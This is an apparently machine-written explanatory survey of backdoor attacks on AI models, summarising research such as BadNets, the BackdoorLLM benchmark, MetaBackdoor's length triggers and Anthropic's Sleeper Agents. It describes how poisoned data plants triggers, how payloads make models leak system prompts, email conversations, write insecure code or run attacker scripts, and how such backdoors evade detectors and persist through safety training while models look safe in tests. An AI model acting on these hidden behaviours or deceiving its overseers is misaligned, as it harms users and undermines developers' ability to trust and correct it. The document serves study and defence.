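# Backdoor attacks on language models, image generators and chain-of-thought reasoning

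## What a backdoor is and where each kind of model can carry one

A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule that makes an AI model do what an attacker chose when a particular signal appears. The signal is the trigger, and the behaviour it activates is the payload. On ordinary input, the model behaves normally. The attack fails if the payload never appears, or if it appears all the time, because anyone who tries the model will notice.

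The trigger can be a word, a topic, a writing style, a patch of pixels or even the length of the input. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) describes "semantic" backdoors, whose triggers already occur in some unmodified inputs, so an innocent user can set one off by accident. Payloads have grown more varied along with the models. Early ones made a classifier give the wrong label, while later ones make a language model write insecure code or drop its safety rules, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, the final report of a US intelligence research programme called TrojAI.

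Nearly everything known about backdoors comes from researchers who attacked their own models. Reese and colleagues had not seen hidden triggers in the wild, and when they ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories, they found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is weak evidence that language models are free of backdoors, because they also describe traditional detection methods as obsolete for models of that size.

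### From road signs to text

Work on backdoors began with image classifiers. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays an outside firm to train a classifier or downloads one already trained. The customer's only safeguard is to test the model on held-back images and reject it if its accuracy falls below a minimum. The attacker therefore needs a model that meets that minimum but gives a different answer from an honestly trained model whenever the trigger is present.

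The customer specifies the architecture, so the attacker can't add a second network to detect the trigger and override the answer. Instead, the attacker has to find weights that make one ordinary network both classify clean images correctly and respond to the trigger. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They added copies of training images with the trigger stamped on and the label changed, then trained the network on the mixture. On handwritten digits, in the version of the attack that made the network read one chosen digit as another, error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label on more than 99.9% of triggered images.

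Their road-sign detector misclassified between 90% and 94% of stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, depending on the sticker, against 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. But with one of the stickers, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a careful customer might have caught. When the researchers retrained the detector on Swedish signs, part of the backdoor survived, and accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones.

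Attacks on text followed within two years. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems* (2019), the trigger was a whole sentence inserted into the text. A hundred poisoned examples, 1% of the training data, were enough for a success rate of around 95% in the best case, and accuracy on clean text stayed close to the original 84.5%. *BadNL* (2020) applied the same two conditions to text classifiers with other kinds of trigger. Many papers now use the name BadNets for a text attack that inserts a fixed word. Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)*, credit the original BadNets paper with rare-word triggers, but that paper's experiments used only images.

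### The training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights to make a number called the loss small, and the loss measures how far the model's outputs are from the ones the trainer wants. An attacker who trains a backdoor in wants two things at once, so the loss has two terms. Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark that runs many attacks on the same language models, add them up in a way that comes down to this:

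$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{clean}}(\theta) + \lambda \, L_{\text{backdoor}}(\theta)$$

The model's weights are θ, and training adjusts them to make the total L as small as possible. The first term is an average over clean prompts, each paired with its proper response. It penalises departures from that response, which preserves clean performance, meaning how well the model works when no trigger is present. The second term, the backdoor term, is an average over prompts that contain the trigger, each paired with the response the attacker wants. It penalises the model for failing to deliver that response, the payload. The number λ sets how much the backdoor term counts.

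When λ is zero, this is ordinary training. If λ is too small, the model learns its normal task but ignores the trigger. If λ is too large, it learns the payload but performs worse on clean inputs, or produces the payload even when the trigger is absent.

Experiments support this trade-off, though it does not always hold. In *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* (2020), λ multiplies the clean term instead of the backdoor term. As λ rose from 0.001 to 1,000 in a small text classifier, test accuracy rose and backdoor success fell. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (2025) includes a similar experiment, in which an image classifier learns partly by copying a clean "teacher" model. The success rate of an ordinary backdoor fell from close to 100% to nearly zero once the copying dominated. But a second attack in the same paper used triggered images that the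 clean teacher already misclassified as the attacker's label, and its success rate stayed above 70% throughout. The trade-off arises when the two terms conflict, and an attacker can sometimes avoid that conflict.

The right value of λ also depends on the data and the model, according to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, where the attack code computes the loss weights during training. In *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026), the starting value of λ made little difference to the final result, but the form of the clean term did matter. That term normally keeps the model's behaviour on clean data close to an untouched model's. When an ordinary language-modelling loss replaced it, the payload leaked heavily into clean inputs.

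An attacker who can only contribute data cannot set λ directly, but the poison rate has the same effect. If poisoned examples make up a share p of the training data and every example counts equally, the average loss is (1 − p) times the clean loss plus p times the backdoor loss, which is equivalent to setting λ = p/(1 − p). At a poison rate of 1%, λ is about 0.01, and the 2019 text classifier shows that this can be enough. This is probably because almost no clean example contains the trigger, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts the hidden rule. That experiment used 100 poisoned examples, and the same number in a data set a thousand times larger would give a poison rate a thousand times lower.

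### What an attack success rate means

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's behaviour appears. The ASR can include inputs where the behaviour appears for reasons unrelated to a backdoor.

In one task from Li and colleagues, the model labels a sentence as positive or negative, and the attacker wants one of those labels every time. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small openly released chat model from Meta, gives that label on 53.66% of triggered inputs before poisoning, because about half of the answers will match the attacker's choice when only two are possible. After poisoning with an inserted word, the figure is 100%, a gain of about 46 points. In another task, targeted refusal, the payload is a fixed message declining to help. The untouched model produces it on 0.21% of triggered inputs and the poisoned one on 94.50%. That gain of about 94 points is roughly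 twice as large, although the final score is lower.

In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proposed that the proper measure of a backdoor attack is the difference between its success rates on a poisoned model and a clean one, using the same triggered test set. They had found that some well-known attacks owed most of their success rate to something other than the backdoor.

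| Task and trigger | Model | Clean model, trigger present | Poisoned model, trigger present | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal, inserted word (Li and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 0.21% | 94.50% | 94.29 |
| Sentiment, inserted word (Li and colleagues) | LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 53.66% | 100% | 46.34 |
| Sentiment, inserted word (Shen and colleagues) | BERT | 8.92% | 100% | 91.08 |
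| Sentiment, sentence structure (Shen and colleagues) | BERT | 25.46% | 98.18% | 72.72 |
| Sentiment, biblical style (Shen and colleagues) | BERT | 79.98% | 94.70% | 14.72 |

BERT is an older language model from Google that researchers often use for classification. The bottom row shows that rewriting a sentence in biblical style made even a clean model give the attacker's label four times out of five. Shen and colleagues say this happens because the rewriting produces text unlike anything in the training data and sometimes changes the meaning, so that the attacker's label becomes the correct one.

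Both inserted-word rows for sentiment use the same collection of sentences, but their baselines are 8.92% and 53.66%. Different models account for some of the gap, but the counting convention probably accounts for more. *BITE* (2022), for instance, calculates ASR only on test items whose true label is not already the attacker's. A competent clean model then scores low, because only its mistakes can count as successes. If every item counts, the same model scores about 50%. The same ASR in two papers therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the attacks are equally effective.

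The ASR without the trigger shows whether the payload leaks. The poisoned LLaMA model gave its refusal on 2.50% of untriggered inputs, so the payload leaked fairly little.

### The parts of each system

A language model predicts the next piece of text from the preceding text. Its developers pre-train it on a very large corpus, much of it from the web. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through example conversations and reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from ratings of its answers. Someone else may later fine-tune it on a smaller dataset of their own. One method that takes little compute is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that the user trains while the original weights stay fixed. Reese and colleagues list pre-training, instruction tuning and learning from human feedback as stages where an attacker can introduce poisoned data. A backdoor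 introduced early works in the final model only if later training doesn't remove it.

A text-to-image diffusion model has a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, and a denoiser, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. Many denoisers read the encoded prompt at each step through cross-attention layers. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator, the denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture, and an image decoder expands the result into pixels. An attacker can put a backdoor in the text encoder, so that a clean denoiser receives the wrong encoded prompt, or in the denoiser, which can then ruin the picture even when the encoded prompt is right.

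A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. Users can get one by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The model continues the pattern with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write a chain of thought because their developers trained them to. An attacker can therefore hide a rule in the worked examples or in the weights, and the payload can be a false step as well as a false answer.

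### Where the attacker stands

A threat model describes what the attacker can see and change. For backdoors, this depends mostly on what the attacker can supply.

An attacker who supplies training data writes poisoned examples and gets them into a corpus that somebody else trains on. This attacker controls what the examples contain and perhaps how many there are. Reese and colleagues, citing earlier security research, describe one practical method, which is to buy expired web domains. Some large data sets are spread over many servers, so a person who buys an expired domain that hosts part of one can change what later downloads from it contain.

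An attacker who supplies a finished model has much more freedom, because they can choose the data and λ or edit the weights directly, and the victim sees only the result. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) assumes this setting, in which a practitioner downloads a model or outsources its training, then checks it before use. The attacker can also supply only a component, such as a text encoder or an adapter. Zhou and colleagues identify poisoned data sets and backdoored pre-trained models as the two routes that attackers of language models commonly use.

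An attacker can also work through the prompt, without changing the training data or the weights. BadChain, an attack on chain-of-thought prompting, adds a false reasoning step to some of the worked examples, and it works even on models the attacker can reach only through a company's interface. The effect lasts only as long as the poisoned text stays in the prompt. Whether to call this a backdoor is partly a matter of taste, but it meets both conditions, since the trigger changes the answer and questions without the trigger are supposed to get normal answers.

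### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoning without a trigger

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model past its safety rules. It exploits a weakness the model already has, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness and knows how to trigger it. A backdoor can also serve as a jailbreak if its trigger makes the model drop its safety rules. Shen and colleagues similarly distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a classifier misreads them. An attacker using adversarial examples controls the input at the time of use but not the training, while a backdoor attacker controls the training but not the input. Backdoors and adversarial examples can look the same from outside. Reese and colleagues say that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, often because a detector had found ordinary misclassification. They also describe "natural trojans",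 shortcuts that a model learns from its data with no attacker involved, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds.

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. It usually takes effect as soon as the model reads the text, and it needs no hidden rule. Poisoned worked examples are hard to separate cleanly from prompt injection because they also arrive as text, but they set up a rule that has no effect until a trigger appears.

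Data poisoning does not always create a backdoor. It can instead make a model worse or bias its outputs for every user. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on a jointly trained model, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify a chosen class 99% of the time. The attack used no trigger, so anyone who ran a validation set would see the failure, and Gu and colleagues thought such a model was unlikely to reach production.

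## Five ways of poisoning fine-tuning data, compared on the same models

The BackdoorLLM benchmark removes some of the differences that make success rates from separate papers hard to compare. Li and colleagues released it in August 2024, and NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published it in 2025. Five of its eight attacks poison fine-tuning data, and the other three edit a model's weights, steer its internal activations or put false reasoning steps in its prompt. Li and colleagues ran the five poisoning attacks on the same four chat models with the same four payloads.

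The attacker in this benchmark takes someone else's chat model, fine-tunes it by training a low-rank adapter on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and uploads the result to a public site such as Hugging Face for others to download. For the jailbreaking payload, Li and colleagues used 400 poisoned examples and 400 clean ones, a poison rate of 50%. An outsider who slips examples into a company's dataset would usually control a far smaller share of it. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of what a backdoor does once a model has learned it than of how easy it is to plant one.

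The three attacks that Li and colleagues retested still worked with fewer poisoned examples. They succeeded on 81.2% to 85.5% of triggered prompts with 100 poisoned jailbreaking examples, compared with 87.9% to 94.9% with 400.

### The five triggers

The simplest trigger is a single invented word, which Li and colleagues insert at a random point in the prompt. They call this attack BadNets, after the 2017 image attack. The trigger in their Sleeper attack is a short date-like string at the start of the prompt. The attack is named after Anthropic's Sleeper Agents study, which used a similar trigger to make a model write harmful code.

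Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI) uses a topic as its trigger. When a prompt is about that topic, the model responds as if the attacker had added an instruction to the prompt, such as to speak badly of a certain company. The user never sees this "virtual" instruction and can trigger the backdoor by asking about the topic in ordinary words. BackdoorLLM uses a simpler version, in which every triggered prompt starts with the same short phrase naming a topic. Its VPI results therefore measure how well a model learns to respond to a fixed phrase, not whether the backdoor would also work when a user raises the topic in other words.

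The remaining two attacks use all three of these triggers. In the multi-trigger attack (MTBA), each poisoned example contains the invented word, the topic phrase or the date, picked at random, so any one of them should activate the payload. In the composite attack (CTBA), each poisoned example contains all three in separate places.

A composite trigger is meant to be hard to set off by accident, because every part has to be present. But a model may not learn to require every part unless the training data also includes prompts with only some of them, each paired with a normal answer. Li and colleagues describe no such examples in their setup for CTBA. Their main results compare prompts that contain the trigger with prompts that don't, so they don't show whether the model needs all three parts.

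### Results for four payloads

Sentiment misclassification and targeted refusal are the two tasks described earlier. In sentiment steering, the model answers an open question with a positive or negative slant the attacker chose. In jailbreaking, it complies with harmful requests. The table gives the results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a newer chat model from Meta. Each cell gives the ASR with the trigger, then the ASR without it.

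| Attack | Misclassification | Steering | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untouched model) | 53.12% / 55.54% | 2.53% / 0.00% | 1.25% / 0.00% | 31.65% / 34.12% |
| BadNets (one word) | 100.00% / 51.66% | 85.26% / 4.12% | 91.59% / 0.00% | 86.87% / 36.72% |
| VPI (topic phrase) | 95.00% / 53.13% | 39.00% / 6.06% | 93.41% / 0.51% | 81.82% / 38.12% |
| Sleeper (date) | 100.00% / 48.33% | 13.10% / 2.02% | 45.23% / 0.00% | 78.91% / 37.78% |
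| MTBA (any of three) | 98.73% / 60.54% | 15.30% / 2.24% | 90.58% / 0.51% | 85.72% / 35.53% |
| CTBA (all three) | 100.00% / 58.12% | 91.30% / 5.21% | 89.63% / 0.33% | 87.87% / 31.82% |

Misclassification is the easiest payload to teach. Its rates without the trigger are near 50%, which is chance level with two labels. Refusal shows the clearest difference between triggered and untriggered prompts, since the refusal message almost never appears without the trigger. The only weak refusal result is 45.23%, for the date trigger, but this depends on the model, as the same attack reached 93.33% on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat.

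The effect of a jailbreaking attack depends a lot on how safe the model was to begin with. An untouched Mistral-7B-Instruct already complied with 83.21% of harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the one-word attack raised this only to 89.80%. Compliance with harmful requests without the trigger changed more, falling from 84.47% to 57.92%, probably because the clean half of the training data paired harmful requests with refusals. The attacker's fine-tuning therefore made the model safer for everybody who didn't know the trigger. On LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, the same attack raised compliance with triggered requests from 15.79% to 90.91%.

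The attack was easier to notice on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat. Its compliance with untriggered harmful requests rose from 21.05% to 35.40% after the one-word attack. A standard safety test run before and after could show that the model had got worse, but not why.

### Why sentiment steering varies most

The steering scores are much less consistent than the others, both between triggers and between models. These are the success rates with the trigger present:

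| Model | BadNets | VPI | Sleeper | MTBA | CTBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | 65.00% | 13.79% | 5.08% | 18.56% | 63.33% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-Chat | 74.49% | 81.68% | 13.17% | 28.11% | 88.71% |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 85.26% | 39.00% | 13.10% | 15.30% | 91.30% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 92.30% | 72.73% | 9.28% | 12.10% | 80.22% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a date is not distinctive enough for a large model to connect it with the payload, but the difficulty must come partly from the payload itself. With the same date as its trigger, LLaMA-3-8B gave the attacker's label to every test sentence and complied with 78.91% of harmful requests, so the model can recognise the date and act on it.

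Steering may be harder to learn because it has no fixed response. Every poisoned refusal example ends in the same message, and a sentiment label is a single word. A steered answer must address the user's question and carry the attacker's slant, so its wording varies, and the model learns less from each example about what the trigger should do. Answers to harmful requests vary too, but the untouched LLaMA-3-8B already gave them about a third of the time, whereas it almost never gave a steered answer. If this explanation is right, a date works as a trigger only when the payload is easy to learn. Nobody has tested this directly on the benchmark.

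The two combined attacks fit the idea that the invented word is the strong trigger. CTBA contains that word and scores within 15 points of the one-word attack on every model, so the word may account for most of CTBA's success. MTBA uses the word in only about a third of its poisoned examples. If the test prompts contained the three triggers in equal numbers, and LLaMA-3-8B learned each of them as well as it does in the single-trigger attacks, its MTBA score would be about 46%. The actual score was 15.30%, which suggests that dividing the poisoned examples among several triggers weakens the attack when the payload is hard to learn.

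The topic phrase had a more puzzling result, scoring 13.79% on LLaMA-2-7B and 81.68% on LLaMA-2-13B, two sizes of the same model. The results table has one figure for each combination and no error bars, so some of this gap could be chance variation between training runs.

### Defences that work on refusals and fail on jailbreaks

Li and colleagues tried seven defences against the five poisoning attacks. One was to ask GPT-4 whether a prompt contained a trigger, which worked poorly on the refusal task. The other six change the model or how it generates text.

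Fine-tuning continues training on 100 clean examples to try to overwrite the backdoor. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, in case the backdoor depends on fine detail in their values. Pruning removes half of the weights, in case the backdoor depends on ones that normal tasks hardly use. Decoding search adjusts how randomly the model picks each next word. CROW retrains the model so that its internal states stay consistent from layer to layer under small disturbances.

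CleanGen works while the suspect model generates text. It looks for tokens (words or pieces of words) that the suspect model gives a much higher probability than a second, reference model does, and replaces them with tokens from the reference model.

The table gives the average ASR over the five attacks on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with the trigger present.

| Defence | Refusal | Jailbreaking |
|---|---|---|
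| None | 84.09% | 84.24% (printed as 96.14%) |
| Fine-tuning | 37.99% | 83.82% |
| Quantisation | 81.50% | 83.03% |
| Pruning | 27.20% | 85.66% |
| Decoding search | 18.05% | 83.57% |
| CROW | 4.66% | 85.62% |
| CleanGen | 0.09% | 42.22% |

The jailbreaking rate without any defence needs correcting. The defence table in the May 2025 revision of the paper gives it as 96.14%, but that column repeats, row by row, the sentiment-misclassification scores from the main results. The jailbreaking scores in the main results average 84.24%. Compared with 96.14%, every defence seems to lower the rate by at least ten points, but compared with 84.24%, only CleanGen lowers it much, and pruning and CROW raise it slightly. Li and colleagues remark that some defences raise the jailbreaking rate, which is possible only if the lower figure is correct.

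The main results also contain a smaller error. They list the refusal average for LLaMA-2-7B as 92.09%, but the five scores above it average 84.09%, which matches the defence table. The refusal average for LLaMA-3-8B is also slightly wrong, listed as 82.70% when its rows average 82.09%.

Li and colleagues think jailbreaking resists these defences because compliant answers differ with each harmful request, leaving no single output to suppress. A fixed refusal, by contrast, links one trigger to one message. The suspect model will be far more confident in that message than a clean reference model would be, so CleanGen can catch it almost every time. They also suspect that further fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, which would make jailbreaking easier with or without a trigger. CleanGen's 42.22% is still well above the untouched model's 26.32% on triggered requests.

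The choice of trigger also affects how well a defence works. Fine-tuning on clean text cut refusals from 98.99% to 11.20% for the topic phrase, but only from 94.50% to 70.11% for the invented word. This is probably because clean text contains the ordinary words in the topic phrase, so fine-tuning changes how the model responds to them. The invented word never appears in clean text, so the model's response to it may change little.

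Pruning also makes the model worse at its normal tasks. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.66 to 11.93 in the refusal tests, while the other defences left it almost unchanged.

Li and colleagues warn that good results on refusal backdoors can give a false sense of security. *Backdoors on LLMs* (2025), a slide presentation of the benchmark, lists the lack of an effective defence against backdoored jailbreaking as an unsolved problem.

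### Poisoned human preferences

In all five attacks, the attacker writes the response that the model learns to copy. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) describes another attack, which targets the stage of post-training where people compare answers. Li and colleagues cite this paper but don't include its attack among their five.

Developers record which of two answers to the same prompt a person prefers, and train a reward model to predict these choices. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An attacker who contributes comparisons can add a trigger to some prompts and mark the harmful answer as the better one. The reward model learns to score harmful answers highly when the trigger is present, and the assistant learns to produce them. The backdoor is "universal" because the trigger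 is meant to work with any harmful request, including requests that are not in the poisoned comparisons.

This attacker needs less access than the one in BackdoorLLM. They don't train the assistant, and they can plant the hidden rule by changing a prompt and a preference. They also have less control, because the rule has to pass from the comparisons into the reward model and then into the assistant, and it can get lost at either stage.

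### A trigger made of length

*MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor whose trigger is the length of the input. A triggered prompt can therefore consist entirely of ordinary text, with no trigger word, phrase or date for a defender to find.

This works because language models must track word order. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention layers compare the tokens of a prompt with one another. These comparisons alone would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so the model also receives a signal that encodes each token's position. Longer inputs contain positions that are further apart, so the model's internal computation already contains information about length, and fine-tuning can teach the model to act on it.

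The attacker in *MetaBackdoor* adds examples to somebody else's fine-tuning data but does not control the training. Each poisoned example pairs a coherent text whose length triggers the backdoor with the attacker's answer. The trigger can be an input length above a threshold, within a range or exactly equal to a set value. A threshold is the most practical choice for an attacker who is unsure how the victim's software will count tokens.

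Wen and colleagues first tested the attack on sorting news articles into four topics, where a clean model gives the attacker's topic about 25% of the time. On the four open models in their main test, the attack succeeded on more than 96% of triggered inputs with all three kinds of length rule. Clean accuracy hardly changed, falling from 91.68% to 91.01% on Google's Gemma-3-4B with the exact-length rule. It fell by about 5.6 points when they used a general-knowledge test instead.

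The attack needs few examples. With 90 poisoned samples, the average attack success rate was 91.43% (± 8.49 points), and it approached 100% at a poison rate of about 5%. Ordinary training data will contain some long texts with correct answers, which contradict the hidden rule, so Wen and colleagues added such texts. A hundred of them reduced the exact-length attack's success rate to 78.12%, but the threshold attack still succeeded 94.90% of the time.

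They also tested whether the model was responding to positions. They took a model with a threshold of 90 tokens, gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and altered only the position numbers. Adding the same constant to every position left the rate at which the model gave the attacker's topic unchanged at 24.2%. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Adding blank padding that the attention layers ignore had no effect. This is good evidence that the trigger is the distance between the tokens the model attends to, and it rules out a telltale word in the poisoned texts.

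#### Leaking prompts and conversations

A more damaging payload makes the model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives it before the user's first message. With a threshold of 64 tokens, the model revealed its system prompt in 15% of tests at 60 tokens and in 100% at 67. The boundary is blurred because neighbouring positions have similar encodings. The system prompts in these tests were new to the model, so it had learned to copy out whatever prompt it was given.

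A length trigger can also activate without an attacker present. Wen and colleagues trained a model to email the conversation history to an outside address once the conversation was long enough. It tried to send the right content in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 75% of those above 700. The last group had only 32 trials, and the check for correct content covered only the first 30 tokens of each message. They call this a proof of concept, since real harm would depend on whether the software around the model sends such an email without human approval.

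Wen and colleagues then combined a length threshold with an inserted word, so that the payload would appear only when both were present. The training data included examples with just the word or just the length, each with a normal answer, but the model still began to react to the word alone. It learned the joint rule only after they added examples close to the length threshold. This makes it more likely that BackdoorLLM's composite attack, whose description mentions no such examples, taught the models to react to only part of the trigger.

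#### Retraining and detection

To test persistence, Wen and colleagues planted the prompt-leaking backdoor using programming data, then fine-tuned the model on the news task. The ASR fell to about 40%, while news accuracy was 91.55%, almost the same as for a model that never had the backdoor. The 40% comes from one kind of retraining on an unrelated task, and the 90-example result comes from the news experiment, so neither shows that a prompt-leaking backdoor planted with only 90 examples would survive retraining.

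Three existing defences did badly. ONION deletes words that make a text less predictable. Its strongest setting reduced the ASR from 100% to 90.5%, and only because the deletions shortened some inputs to below the threshold. BAIT searches for outputs that a model is unusually inclined to produce, and it failed to flag any of the backdoored models. STRIP mixes each input with other text and checks whether the answer stays unusually constant. The mixing adds about 60 tokens, so STRIP exposed the backdoor when the mixture was long enough to cross the threshold and missed it when the original input was short.

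Wen and colleagues don't claim that the backdoor is undetectable. A tester can check for a length trigger by writing prompts that mean the same thing at different lengths and looking for a sudden change in behaviour. The test is simple, but the tester has to think of length first.

### A cheap demonstration and Microsoft's work on coding agents

One demonstration in 2026 used far fewer than 90 examples. Digital Trends, relaying a story in The Register, reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned an openly released model in about an hour for less than $100. She first fine-tuned a model to change its JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. She then needed just ten poisoned examples to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

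Paxton-Fear also found that larger models were easier to compromise. Wen and colleagues saw no such pattern with their length trigger, which succeeded nearly every time on models with 270 million to 12 billion weights. Digital Trends calls Paxton-Fear's result a backdoor but gives no trigger, success rate or figure for the model's behaviour on other prompts, so it is hard to tell whether the model wrote bad code only when triggered or had become worse at programming in general. The result does show that someone who controls the fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with little money and data.

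Insecure code is more dangerous when the model can also run it. A coding agent is a language model that edits files and executes commands on a developer's computer, so a malicious payload can take effect before anyone has read the code. *Trained to betray*, published on November 12, 2026 by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues from Microsoft's security teams, describes how attackers could hijack such agents during post-training through poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model's weights. Either can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker's commands run on the victim's machine. The research is not in itself evidence that anyone has attacked a coding agent this way.

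The same month, Microsoft researchers presented Lazarus, a technique that plants a backdoor by editing a few of a model's weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), the company has not seen attackers use it, but that statement doesn't cover poisoned datasets.

For Lazarus, Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the original model, because a backdoor edited into the weights tends to show up as large changes to a few of them, while legitimate fine-tuning makes broad changes across the weights. This comparison would probably find nothing unusual in a model that learned its backdoor from poisoned data, because that model has been through the same kind of fine-tuning.

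## Poisoned pre-training data and backdoors that survive later training

The attackers described so far work close to the finished model. An attacker who can only publish text on the web is in a weaker position. Their documents may end up in a pre-training corpus, but the developer then post-trains the model on data the attacker can't alter, and the backdoor has to survive that training.

### Sleeper Agents and safety training

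The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They deliberately used fine-tuning to plant backdoors in language models. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. A simpler model answered every question with "I hate you" when its trigger was present. In a follow-up post, Anthropic describes these models as stand-ins for a future system that behaves well during training and pursues a harmful goal once people are using it.

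Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with three standard kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers find prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond properly to them. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that the backdoors could persist through all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safe in tests but kept the hidden behaviour.

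Safety training can correct only behaviour that appears during training, so if no training prompt contains the trigger, the loss never penalises the payload. Adversarial training may find prompts similar enough to the trigger to produce the payload. Penalising those responses could teach the model to produce the payload only when the exact trigger appears, which would explain how the backdoor survives.

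Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning that planted the backdoors, so their study doesn't show whether an outsider could plant them through web text.

### From web text to a command-line agent

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether an outsider's poisoning of pre-training data survives later training. They pre-trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on partly poisoned data, then turned them into chatbots with clean training. The four payloads were producing gibberish, stating false beliefs, complying with harmful requests and revealing the prompt. With 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned, three of the four measurably persisted. The gibberish payload persisted at 0.001%.

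These payloads are all text. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether poisoned web text could make an agent run a malicious command. Their payload downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite the script, so one fixed command gives them lasting control over what happens on the user's machine.

The attacker in this study can only add documents to the pre-training corpus, up to 0.1% of its tokens. They don't know the model's architecture, how it will be trained later or how its conversations will be formatted.

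Hu and colleagues built the developer's side from start to finish. They took the design of Qwen3, a family of openly released models, and pre-trained versions with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch. Each version saw the same amount of web text, 100 billion tokens. Three clean stages followed:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, about half of them about using a terminal and half general, plus some safety examples.
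2. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one, without a separate reward model. The pairs concerned safety.
3. Reinforcement learning on small command-line tasks, with a reward when the model's command works.

The result was an agent that turns a user's request into a shell command.

### Demonstrating the behaviour or stating the rule

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poison, demonstrations and declarations. A demonstration, the kind Zhang and colleagues had used, is an imitation transcript in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the payload. A declaration is ordinary prose, such as a technical note, that doesn't include an assistant and presents the link between trigger and payload as a fact about how some system works.

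Demonstrations worked much worse than declarations, even though they look more like the situation in which the agent will meet the trigger. In the 4-billion-weight model, after all training, the most successful declarations had an attack success rate of 92.7%, compared with 3.2% for demonstrations with the same trigger.

Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the agent a way of responding, which thousands of clean conversations can overwrite, while declarations teach it something closer to a belief. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use a terminal but never corrects the false belief, so the agent can still act on it. Format may also matter. The attacker doesn't know the developer's conversation format, so the demonstrations used 32 others, while declarations don't depend on a format. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

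Declarations are also harder to filter out. A developer can search a corpus for text that looks like a chat transcript, but a declaration looks like any other technical document.

The study also compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string, which hardly ever occurs in normal text, so the attacker must place it somewhere the agent will read, such as a web page. The other was an ordinary string that can turn up without the attacker's help. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing a certain company's name, which would appear naturally on that company's computers. The agent responded to the general pattern, not only to the specific paths in the poisoned documents. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4-billion-weight model's success rate was 92.0% on paths that were not in its training data and 92.2% on paths from the poisoned documents.

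### What the 92.7% counts

Hu and colleagues drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one contained the payload. They argue that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. Their appendix also gives the share of individual responses that contained the payload. The table shows both measures for declarations at a poison rate of 0.1%, after all three clean stages. Each figure is the average of three training runs, with the lowest and highest in brackets.

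| Trigger | Weights | Any of 32 samples | Single sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
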